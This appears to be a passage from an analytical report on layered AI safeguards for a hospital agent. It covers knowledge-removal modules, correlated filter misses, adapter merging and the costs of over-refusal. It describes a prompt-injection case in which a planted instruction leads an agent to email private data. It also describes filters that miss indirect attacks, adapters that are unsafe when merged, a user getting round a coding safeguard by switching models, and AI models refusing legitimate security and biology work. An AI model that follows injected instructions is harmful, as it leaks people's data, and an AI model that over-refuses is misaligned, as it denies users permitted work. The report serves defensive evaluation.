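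They measured this trade-off on a small model trained on children's stories, with certain story topics as the "restricted subjects". Their measure, the compute ratio, compares a model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A ratio of 0.7 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as the ordinary model did after 70% of its training. When no restricted stories updated the shared weights, the ratio was 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on topics whose module was on and 0.69 on removed topics. When all restricted stories updated the shared weights, the ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Developers therefore have to balance the model's overall performance against how completely a topic can be removed.

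### Comparison with models that never saw the subject

The children's stories also give the most detailed comparison between GRAM and filtered models, which train without the restricted text.

| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Removed, then briefly retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
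| LoRA added to a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matches the filtered models in every column. Even a model that never saw a topic reaches 0.78 on it, because it can learn most of what it needs to predict the words from other stories. MaxEnt is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model but mostly hides it, since brief retraining restores nearly all of it. The LoRA model has low figures on removed topics, but it was also worse at general stories, probably because part of its training budget went to the adapters. Its low figures therefore don't necessarily mean cleaner removal.

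The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights. It was trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four areas: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code that a company might want to restrict. GRAM again roughly matched the filtered models on general text, on the areas it kept and on the areas it removed, and brief retraining restored little of the removed knowledge.

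LoRA did the same when the team trained a separate adapter for each area on a base model that had never seen any of the four. Adapters can isolate knowledge well if the developer keeps that knowledge out of the base model. In a further test on smaller models, the team combined GRAM's training method with LoRA adapters, and the ordinary training sequence with extra blocks of neurons. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the kind of module.

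Like GRAM, LoRA needed a fifth of the filtered models' training compute, but the saving depends on how many versions a developer wants. A developer who needs only one restricted version and one full version would save half the compute.

GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules ran together and when training labels were incomplete. Incomplete labels are likely in practice because nobody can sort an entire training collection perfectly. To test this, the team removed the labels from half the data for a model with 400 million weights. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled text as general, so restricted knowledge got into the shared weights and the ratio on removed subjects was 0.85. For GRAM, they switched on every module whenever a label was missing, and the ratio was only 0.60.

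The team's explanation, which they haven't tested directly, is that a module already specialised in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Real labelling errors may also be more systematic than the missing labels in this test. For example, if a sorting program always overlooks one branch of virology, the module may never specialise in that branch.

### Larger models, and what remains after removal

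The team trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on removed subjects, and brief retraining helped them less. The filtered models showed the same trend.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is thinnest for the largest models. The team ran each method only once at 2 and 5 billion weights, and it also changed how it combined updates for the 5-billion-weight models. The change stops updates from general text diluting what a module learns. In a single test at 200 million weights, it raised GRAM's ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed the ratio on removed subjects, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. The team therefore considers its 5-billion-weight result for kept virology anomalous. The trend for removed subjects is probably more reliable.

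The compute ratio also doesn't measure a model's absolute ability in the removed subjects, and whether someone can misuse the model depends on that ability. Roland and colleagues point out that the bigger models are still better at these subjects than the smaller ones, even though they fall further behind ordinary models of the same size.

All these results measure how well a model predicts text. None measures whether it can complete a virology task or write a working program, and these abilities may not decline when text prediction does. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

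In a LessWrong discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether removal would still help once models can work out missing knowledge or learn it as they go. The reply was that it would, because the developer could detect a user giving the model a large amount of virology to read, and the attempt would take more computing power than asking a model that already knew the subject. This is a good answer for a model that the developer runs, but a much weaker one for a model that anyone can download, because nobody would be watching what its users give it to read.

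### What would settle the question at frontier scale

A developer could test separation at larger scale by choosing one restricted subject and training three models: an ordinary model, a model that never sees the subject, and a GRAM model. All three should then go through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, because that training might weaken the separation. Repeating this at several sizes above 5 billion weights would be expensive, but far cheaper than testing every combination of subjects.

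The tests should measure performance on tasks and report absolute scores. For virology, independent specialists could write questions on the restricted material and on nearby subjects that the model should keep, such as immunology and the treatment of infections. An average over general web text could hide serious damage to those nearby subjects. If turning the module off removes only the restricted knowledge, the GRAM model with its module off should match the filtered model on the restricted questions and the ordinary model on the nearby ones.

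The testers should also retrain the filtered model and the GRAM model on increasing amounts of virology text, from half a million tokens to hundreds of millions, and record how much each needs to reach a given score. If the GRAM model needs much less, some of the knowledge was still in its shared weights. The two models may instead need the same amount, while larger versions of both score higher on restricted tasks even before retraining. In that case, GRAM is separating the knowledge as intended, and the remaining ability comes from general text. Better separation wouldn't remove that ability, so the developer would have to restrict more of the training data or rely on other safeguards.

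## What happens when several modules run together?

The hospital plans to run a filter, tools, skills and an adapter at the same time, and it may want a second filter behind the first. Suppose each filter misses 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the harmful requests that got past the first, so 1% get past both. If the second filter misses 60% of them, because both filters tend to miss the same requests, 6% get past both. The second filter still reduces misses from 10% to 6%, but that is six times as many as the hospital would have if the mistakes were independent.

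Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are independent. The hospital's 6% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. A maker can measure its own filter's miss rate, but someone has to run both filters on the same requests to measure ρ.

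### Filters that miss the same requests

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran seven filters on 647 harmful requests. Four of the filters were guard models, and three read the activations of the base model, Gemma 4 31B. Each request came in three wordings: indirect, direct and blunt. Karne set every filter to flag 1% of ordinary chat messages.

All seven filters flagged more requests as the wording got blunter. WildGuard flagged 54% of the indirect versions and 99% of the blunt ones, and Qwen3Guard flagged 40% and 99%. This pattern alone makes their misses overlap. If half of all harmful requests are blunt and half indirect, and the two filters err independently within each half, nearly all the misses fall in the indirect half. There, 46% × 60%, or 27.6%, of requests get past both filters, which is 13.8% of all harmful requests. Multiplying the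 overall miss rates, 23.5% for WildGuard and 30.5% for Qwen3Guard, would give only 7.2%.

Karne counted how often filters missed the same requests, using 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two filters missed more of the same requests than independent filters would, but never by more than 23 requests. The bigger problem was that every filter was weak on these requests on its own. Even the best one, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them.

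A second filter also adds false positives. To make a fair comparison, Karne tightened the thresholds until each pair together flagged only 1% of ordinary messages. The best pair then missed 163 requests, and all seven filters together missed 184. With the original thresholds, the best pair missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of ordinary messages. When Karne loosened gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold until it also flagged 1.8%, it missed 116 alone. For requests like these, a hospital would do about as well by loosening its better filter as by adding a second one.

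Training can reduce the shared weakness. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, and its recall on new indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%. The retrained filter also flagged 9% of harmless requests that contain words like "kill", up from 0.4%. A filter trained this way would probably complement an ordinary one better than a second ordinary filter would, though Karne didn't test that pair.

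Filters built on language models may also share errors because the underlying models make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the trend. But in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), where five models looked for attacks in security logs, 350 distinct false alarms came from only one or two models each, so requiring three models to agree would have removed all of them. The study provides less evidence about missed attacks, which are harder to compare because a model that misses an attack reports nothing.

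### Filters that repeat the model's own refusals

In an earlier example, the hospital's filter caught 45 of 50 harmful questions, but the base model would have refused 39 of those anyway. Karne found this kind of overlap in real models. Gemma refused 307 of the indirect requests and answered 340. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests Gemma refused but only 4% of those Gemma answered, so it added almost no protection on the second group. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 63% and 55%, respectively. Gemma, like the filters, seems to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm.

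In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted how many of a system's refusals came from the filter. These are easy to identify because the filter replaces the model's answer with a fixed sentence when it blocks a request. In one test on disguised requests, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100, and the base models refused another 34 to 44. Reporting only the total would attribute more than twice as many refusals to the filter as it made.

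In another test, harmful requests reached the model through an input that text-only filters don't read. A system with a text-only filter still refused 91 of 100 requests, but the filter made none of those refusals. A system whose filter read both inputs refused all 100, and its filter made 99 of those refusals. With a base model that usually answers such requests, the filter that read both inputs cut harmful answers from 60% to 2%, while systems with text-only filters stayed at 59% and 61%. A hospital with a text-only filter could therefore lose most of its protection against such requests by changing its base model, even if the filter stayed the same.

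A second filter should add more if it reads something the first one doesn't. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 exchanges with seven small and medium-sized open models, and at least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Filters trained to predict which exchanges would be harmful scored up to 0.885 out of 1 when they read the answer, but no more than 0.51 when they read only the prompt. This favours pairing an input filter with an output filter over running two input filters.

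### A stack that behaves differently from its parts

Filters that only read and block text combine predictably, because the system refuses whatever any of them flags. Other safeguards change what the model reads or how it answers, and these can affect one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed added seven safeguards of both kinds to Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They tested the safeguards one at a time and then together against an automated attacker that adapted to its target.

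A guard model with 8 billion weights provided nearly all the protection. By itself it cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, and adding the other six safeguards brought it to 2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers therefore tested the other six without it. If the combination failed only on harmful requests that had beaten all six separately, the attacker would succeed 47% of the time. The measured rate was 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone, so combining them gave less than half of the predicted improvement over the best single safeguard. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

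The safeguards' failures are associated partly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered whichever safeguards are in place. This accounted for about 70% of the association on Vicuna, but only about a third on Llama 2, which is more cautious.

The effect on harmless requests was larger. Tested separately, at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless requests. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that had gone through with each safeguard on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these extra refusals to two safeguards that change how the model answers. One adds an instruction that makes refusal more likely, and the other asks the model several times with slightly altered prompts and takes a vote. Vicuna is an old and weak model, and few operators would install this particular stack, so the 83% refusal rate doesn't indicate how a modern system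 would behave. But the 23 new refusals show that combining safeguards can produce errors that testing each one separately would miss.

### Filters in front of an agent with tools

Connecting a tool can create a gap in a filter that worked well before, because the tool brings in a new kind of text. For example, Llama Guard classifies either the user's messages or the agent's, and the result of a database query is neither.

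Fomin gives an example in which a user asks for a laptop's details, and the product record that a tool returns contains an instruction to email the user's search history to someone else. The instruction would be an ordinary request if the user had written it, and it contains nothing violent or obscene for a content filter to detect. To recognise the problem, a filter needs information about what the user asked for, which text came from the tool, and what the agent's other tools can do. Llama Guard and Meta's PromptGuard 2 accept only text and have no input for tool definitions, so they can't evaluate attacks of this kind.

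In a workshop paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Fomin tested those two production filters and a Llama model prompted to act as a judge. The three detected between 7% and 37% of indirect attacks, where the harmful instruction arrives in material that the agent reads.

Meta designed Llama Guard to judge conversations, so these rates are mainly a reason not to rely on it for a different job. Fomin's probes did better at the same false-positive rate, though his leave-one-dataset-out tests suggest that they too would do worse on attacks from a new source. The hospital should at least find out whether its harness sends tool results to the filter and whether anyone has tested the filter on them.

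### Several skills in one task

Skills can depend on one another's results. In the hospital's case, one skill might get the kidney reading, another convert the opioid dose and a third write the note for the chart. If the agent converts the dose first, it may do so without accounting for the kidney reading.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether organising the skills helps, using the 41 SkillsBench tasks that come with at least three skills. The agent always had the same skills, but the instructions for using them differed. The plainest version contained only an instruction to consult the skills. A sequence added the order in which to use them. A stage plan divided the work into stages and gave each a goal. A dependency graph listed every use of a skill, the files it should produce and the later steps that need those files.

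| Configuration | No skills | Skills, no organisation | Sequence | Stage plan | Dependency graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 44.7% | 52.0% | 52.8% | 55.3% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 35.0% | 39.8% | 48.0% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 11.4% | 21.1% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 27.6% |

Organising the skills in a dependency graph raised scores by 6.5, 11.4 and 6.5 points over leaving them unorganised, while arranging them in a sequence added less than a point in two of the three configurations. The unorganised skills added 5 to 10 points on these tasks, compared with 11 to 15 points on all 87 tasks in the same configurations. Agents may therefore find several skills harder to use than one or two, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

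One task shows how a graph can help. The agent had to read dates and totals from photographed receipts and put them in a spreadsheet. The stage plan combined reading the text and picking out the fields in one stage, whereas the graph required the agent to save the text first and then the fields. GPT-5.5 failed all three attempts under each of the other arrangements and passed all three with the graph. In one of the runs with the graph, it noticed problems in the fields, extracted them again from the saved text and rebuilt the spreadsheet.

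The graph's advantage over the stage plan is uncertain, however. Each pass rate comes from 123 runs, and across the three configurations only seven more runs out of 369 passed with the graph than with the stage plan. Four of those seven came from GPT-5.5, and three came from the receipts task alone. Cheng and colleagues found the extra benefit almost entirely in tasks with five or six skills, which is plausible, but there were only 11 such tasks.

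The researchers also wrote all the plans by hand, so some of the gain may come from a person having done part of the agent's planning. A plan without skills might have helped as well, but nobody tested that. Writing down which step needs which result is still worthwhile for the hospital, because it takes little time.

### Merging adapters

Two adapters can be active at once if the developer adds both corrections to the base model's weights. Leaving out the scaling factors, a layer with input x then computes

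Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

Each adapter learned its correction with only the base model present. When two adapters are combined, the first layer's output already reflects both corrections, so in later layers each adapter receives inputs that did not occur in its training. Even if each adapter was trained well, their joint effect was never trained.

Some methods of merging add the Bs together and the As together before multiplying, which gives

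(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms connect the input patterns of one adapter to the output patterns of the other, and neither was learned in training. As *Mostly Reading* (2026) points out, merging N adapters this way creates N(N − 1) such cross terms, or 12 for four adapters. In that paper's tests on adapters that each store a document, a method with cross terms did about as well as one without them or slightly better. On eight vision tasks, however, scores were about ten points lower with cross terms.

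In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, covering mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. Adding all four at full strength lowered the model's score on school maths problems from 70.7% to 60.3%, and on a programming test from 62.8% to 44.5%. Adding each at half strength raised the maths score to 70.5% and the programming score to 56.1%.

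Running the adapters at half strength moves the model closer to having no adapters, so it may be less of a solution than it looks. When the researchers tested the adapters singly, only one of six results was a clear improvement, of one point, so the merged model had little benefit to preserve. The maths adapter's change to the weights was also about ten times as large as any of the others, so it may have caused much of the damage by itself. A small search for better settings supports this, since the best setting for school maths subtracted half of the maths adapter instead of adding it.

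The base model's version also matters. Including one adapter made for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 raised the loss on maths problems to 21.7 points. Someone who saw only the final score could have attributed the whole loss to the merging method.

Other studies find interference between adapters that work well alone. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) merged one to five adapters, using only those that held the documents a question came from. Answers were best with one adapter and got steadily worse as the number grew. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) suggests that LoRA adapters are harder to merge than fully retrained models because each has only a few directions, and different tasks tend to compete for the same strong ones.

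Choosing adapters separately for each request may avoid much of this. The method in *LoRA on the Go* (2025) gives high weight to the adapters that seem relevant to the current input and almost none to the rest, and the paper reports that destructive interference wasn't a dominant effect. This is the developers' assessment of their own method, but it fits the evidence that running fewer adapters at once does less damage.

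Combining modules can reduce safety as well as accuracy. *Colluding LoRA* (March 2026) showed that adapters that are harmless alone can make a model unsafe when merged. A hospital that tests what its model refuses with each adapter separately still has to repeat the test with the adapters merged.

### Tools that are dangerous together

Adding tools gives the model more options to choose from, but even a few tools can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the hospital's agent can read referral letters from outside, search patient charts and send email. A letter might contain a malicious instruction to look up private patient data and email it to an attacker outside the hospital. An agent with all three abilities could carry out that instruction.

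Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. Without outside letters, a stranger cannot give the agent instructions. Without the charts, the agent has nothing private to reveal, and without email or another way to send information out, the data stays in the hospital. Each tool may work exactly as its maker promised, so a test of the email tool alone would find nothing wrong.

The combination of access to sensitive data, untrusted input and external communication seems to be common. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports on an analysis of hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills by Noma Security, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem. Half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also had the other two features. That figure doesn't apply to all servers, but it could still understate the risk to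 an agent connected to several, because one server may supply private data and another a way to send it out.

Noma recommends limiting what an agent can do, how much it can do without approval and whose permissions it uses. The hospital could let the agent send email only to internal addresses, or require a person to approve every message to an outsider. Neither measure depends on a filter recognising the malicious letter, which matters given the detection rates Fomin measured.

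### Which combinations to test

In each of these cases, the makers could test their own modules carefully and still miss the problem, because it arises only when the modules run together. The number of combinations doubles with each optional module, so ten modules give 1,024, of which 45 are pairs. Testing only the pairs would miss the danger in the hospital's tools, which arises only when all three are running.

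The hospital can test the full combination it plans to run, then test it again with each module removed in turn. For ten modules, that means testing 11 configurations, and it shows what each module contributes when the other nine are running. The results can mislead when modules overlap. If two filters catch the same requests, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both look useless, but removing both could let all of those requests through.

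## What modules cost in computing, delay and wrongly refused requests

Filters, tools and skills add computing and delay to every request, including the great majority that would have been fine without them. With filters, the harmless work they block is often a bigger loss than the added computing and delay.

### A million requests, a hundred of them harmful

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 95%. The filter catches 95 harmful requests. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so only one flag in 54 is right. If the rate is 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless requests, and roughly one flag in six is right. In general,

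share of flags that are right = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. When π is this small, f has far more influence than r. Perfect recall would catch only five more harmful requests, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% spares about 4,500 harmless ones. Those five could still matter more than the 4,500 if they concern nerve gas. The formula counts mistakes and doesn't weigh them.

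A rate of 0.05% is negligible for someone who asks a chatbot one question, but an agent may trigger hundreds of checks in one run. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For 100 checks, that is about 5% when f is 0.05% and 39% when f is 0.5%.

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 is hard to interpret because it counts sessions rather than requests. According to Kilo, a company that makes coding tools, Anthropic said its classifiers sent requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a session can be one question or an eight-hour agent run with hundreds of tool calls. Five percent of sessions would mean one request in 20 if every session had a single request, but only one in 2,000 if every session had 100 requests and each affected session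 had just one rerouted.

### Why a refusal rate on live traffic isn't a false-positive rate

An operator can easily count how much live traffic its filter refuses. The 0.05% that Anthropic reports for its newest constitutional classifiers is a rate of this kind. It includes the harmful requests that the filter was right to stop:

share refused = πr + (1 − π)f

Nobody labels live traffic as harmful or harmless, so the operator sees only the share of all requests that the filter blocks. In the million-request example, that share is 0.51%, close enough to the false-positive rate of 0.5% to serve as an estimate. In the hospital example, where one question in 200 was harmful, the filter blocked 1.45% of questions, well above its false-positive rate of 1%.

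The live rate can also hide a serious problem because it averages over all users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 500 of a million requests, and toxicologists sent 1,000 of the million. If half the wrongly flagged requests are theirs, the filter refuses a quarter of what they send, while the overall rate is only 0.05%. If they then switch to another model, the overall rate falls even though the filter hasn't improved.

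Test sets tend to overstate how often filters refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. A popular one, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts containing words often found in dangerous requests, along with 200 unsafe prompts. A filter may refuse a tenth of those harmless prompts but hardly any ordinary messages, so a buyer needs to know both rates.

### How long a check takes

A filter's delay depends largely on how much it writes before giving a verdict. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, timed three filters with 8 billion weights on the same graphics processor:

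| Filter | How it decides | Time per check | Tokens per check | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Single pass | 0.11 s | 3.7 | 75.6 |
| CoLaGuard | Internal reasoning | 0.34 s | 12.9 | 83.8 |
| GuardReasoner | Written reasoning | 4.41 s | 289.4 | 83.8 |

Checking a million requests one at a time would take Llama Guard 3 about 31 hours, CoLaGuard about 95 hours and GuardReasoner more than 1,200 hours. Having a filter write less text saves much more time than using a smaller model. The version of GuardReasoner with 3 billion weights still took 3.8 seconds per check.

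CoLaGuard is Sai and colleagues' own filter. They first trained a model to write out its reasoning before a verdict, then replaced the written steps with hidden ones, a few at a time. In a hidden step, the model feeds a blend of its last internal state and its next-word prediction back in as the next input, without choosing a word. After training, it takes six hidden steps and then writes its verdict. This made CoLaGuard 12.9 times faster than GuardReasoner, with 22.4 times fewer tokens and the same average score.

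CoLaGuard's speed gain over written reasoning is convincing. Its 8-point advantage over Llama Guard 3 is weaker evidence for the value of reasoning. In Sai and colleagues' tests, CoLaGuard scored 80.9 with no hidden steps, which preserved about two thirds of the advantage. Training data may explain much of what remained, because half of the ten tests come from the same collections as CoLaGuard's training examples. WildGuard, which also gives its verdict without reasoning first, averages 82.5 on the same tests. A buyer who needs speed may therefore lose very little by choosing a well-trained single-pass filter.

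Hidden reasoning also leaves nothing for a person to read. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that this may make biases from the training data harder to detect.

Checking requests in two stages, as Anthropic's classifiers do, also saves time. If GuardReasoner read only the 5% of requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged, checking a request would take 0.33 seconds on average, but GuardReasoner could not catch anything that Llama Guard 3 missed.

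Users don't always notice the delay from a safety check. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains that an input check can run alongside the main model, but an output check may have to hold back text until the check is finished. Blocking a request early can save money, because the main model doesn't have to answer it.

Artificial Analysis compared filters on 7,232 prompts from three public collections, including XSTest, and timed each filter on 450 of them. It found no single best filter, because some caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones. NVIDIA, which makes several of the filters, was its partner in the work, though Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. It published its method and prompts, so others can check the results.

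The timings apply to one request at a time on fast processors, so they don't show how fast a filter runs under heavy load. They also cover only checks on prompts. Artificial Analysis timed OpenAI's moderation service over the internet and the other filters on its own machines, so the service's time isn't directly comparable.

### Paying for safety with refusals

A slower design doesn't necessarily avoid the choice between unsafe answers and wrong refusals. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, tested a filter that separates judging the facts from applying the policy. The base model, Phi-3 with 14 billion weights, first writes an answer. It then judges 16 statements about the exchange, such as "the request is harmful" or "the answer is a refusal". For each statement, the filter compares the probabilities that the model gives to the words "True" and "False":

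p = q_true ÷ (q_true + q_false)

A logic program combines these numbers using written rules. If any rule for unsafe answers scores above 0.5, the program recommends refusing or rewriting. Otherwise, if a rule for over-refusal scores above 0.5, it recommends answering helpfully. The base model then uses this advice to write the final answer. Staff can read every number and rule, which they can't do with CoLaGuard.

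The results on XSTest's 450 prompts were:

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 2.0% | 22.0% | 12.3 s |
| Policy added to the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% | 14.8 s |
| Model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% | 33.4 s |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% | 30.4 s |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more unsafe answers and refused 23 more harmless prompts. That may be a good trade-off on a test set with nearly as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. If a hospital received 100 harmless prompts of this kind for each harmful one, the same rates would produce about 167 extra refusals for every unsafe answer prevented.

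Without a guard, the model takes about 12 seconds to answer, so PL-Guard adds about 18 of its 30 seconds. Much of that added time is probably spent writing the second answer, because cutting the statements from 16 to four saved less than five seconds. The refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Another language model, Qwen, graded the answers in the table, but a simple search for refusal phrases put PL-Guard's over-refusal at 34%.

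### Judging the answer instead of the request

An input filter has to treat a suspicious question as harmful, even if the base model would have answered it with a warning. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) introduces OutGuard, which is designed to block a request only if the model's answer would be harmful. It works on models that take images as well as text. During training, five language models voted on whether each answer was harmful, and small classifiers learned to predict the result from the base model's activations. In use, OutGuard follows the majority vote of the best classifiers.

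On test data similar to its training data, OutGuard wrongly blocked 6 to 7% of safe cases, compared with more than 60% for most of the existing filters in the study. Li and Zhan also retrained one of these filters, LoD, on OutGuard's labels, which mark harmful answers rather than harmful requests. With the LLaVA model, retraining cut LoD's wrong blocks from 63% to 11%, compared with 7% for OutGuard. The change of labels therefore seems to matter much more than OutGuard's new design. However, retraining also raised LoD's share of missed harmful cases from 0.3% to 9.5%, compared with 5.5% for OutGuard.

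The gains shrink on new material. OutGuard wrongly blocked 21 to 26% of safe cases from unfamiliar collections and 58 to 63% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The other filters did worse on XSTest, at 71 to 100%, but few operators would accept even OutGuard's rate. These rates aren't comparable with PL-Guard's, because Li and Zhan used different models and added a computer-generated picture to each prompt.

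OutGuard took 0.21 seconds on average to make a decision, and its classifiers needed 1.37 GB of memory on top of LLaVA's 13.16 GB. Li and Zhan say that OutGuard can decide before the model finishes its answer, but their formulas use the activations for every token in the answer. A hospital that rents a closed model can't use OutGuard or any other filter that reads activations.

### The tokens that tools and skills use

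The cost of tools comes mostly from repetition. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the instructions, the tool descriptions and the whole history each time. If the instructions and descriptions take S tokens and each step adds h tokens to the history, then over N calls the model reads

N × S + h × N(N − 1) ÷ 2

With S = 10,000 and h = 500, ten calls use 122,500 tokens and twenty use 295,000. Doubling the number of calls more than doubles the total because the history grows with each call.

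*Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025) measured token use and delay for nine models with three MCP servers, which gave them access to the time, a web browser and Google Maps. The average task took 49,000 to 877,000 tokens and 32 to 245 seconds, depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote only 1% of the tokens it used and read the rest. Token counts are a poor guide to price. Gemini 2.0 Flash used five times as many tokens per task as Claude, but by the published figures a task cost about 18 cents with Gemini and 33 cents with Claude.

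The text the model reads grew roughly in line with the number of connected tools. Failed calls made it grow much faster, because each failure stayed in the history while the model tried again. Ding and colleagues recommend software that detects these retry loops and stops the task.

The experiments ended in May 2025, so today's amounts will differ. They also didn't include the same tasks without tools, so the comparison is with general traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Requests with tools to Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 123,000 tokens, compared with 2,800 in general traffic. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the averages were 27,500 with tools and 29,500 in general traffic, possibly because much of Claude's general traffic already came from agents with long prompts.

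The model also processes skill descriptions on every call, so the 5,000 tokens of descriptions for fifty installed skills come to 50,000 over ten calls. If the agent opens a main file of 5,000 tokens on the first call, the file stays in the history for the other nine and adds another 45,000. Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which reduces the added cost. A skill can also save more tokens than it adds if it spares the agent enough steps, so a hospital should record tokens as well as results in its paired tests.

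### Who gets stopped

Over-refusal most hurts people whose honest work resembles an attack. In April 2026, the security researcher Graham Helton asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, and a filter blocked the question as a cyber violation (Helton, 2026, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one suspicious passage earlier in a conversation could also make the filter reject a simple follow-up, so researchers had to restart the session.

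A product engineer had a similar experience when he asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. According to techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), he switched to GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it. He argues that criminals will do the same, so the block hinders only defenders.

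His argument is strong for routine work that weaker models can also do. Anthropic itself found that several less capable models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report. His argument is much weaker for abilities that only the newest models have.

Some wrong refusals are intentional. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A minor jailbreak then tends to unlock only material within the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and acknowledges that many users found the safeguards "overly broad".

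Later versions block fewer requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that drop comes from the company now letting Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, so the figure doesn't show how much better the classifier has become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

In biology, even a perfect classifier would leave many researchers without access. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from work on toxic parts of snake venom, and a request for such work looks much the same whoever sends it. After the August update, Anthropic still treated virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use (useful for both good and harm) and said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

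Connecting more modules can also lead to more refusals. Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger the classifiers on Opus 5 and 5.5, because they check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A pharmacist might ask a harmless question and get a refusal because a search tool returned an article on poisons.

### Passing the request to a weaker model

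A wrong refusal does less harm if the user still gets an answer, as when Fable 5 falls back to an Opus model. Developers can make the fallback automatic, and Anthropic tells them which classifier blocked the request, so they can tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 with the weaker Opus 4.8 as its fallback answered 93.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly in tests by the company Vals AI. When Vals counted each blocked question as a failure, the score fell to 55.6%. The classifiers had therefore blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered nearly all of the blocked ones correctly. The average over Vals's main set of tests fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, so a buyer who saw only that average would miss the problem in science.

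Users lose more when the classifiers divert responses on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, a test for agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the classifiers diverted its responses, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the whole test. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, but users seem to get roughly the weaker model's performance on them.

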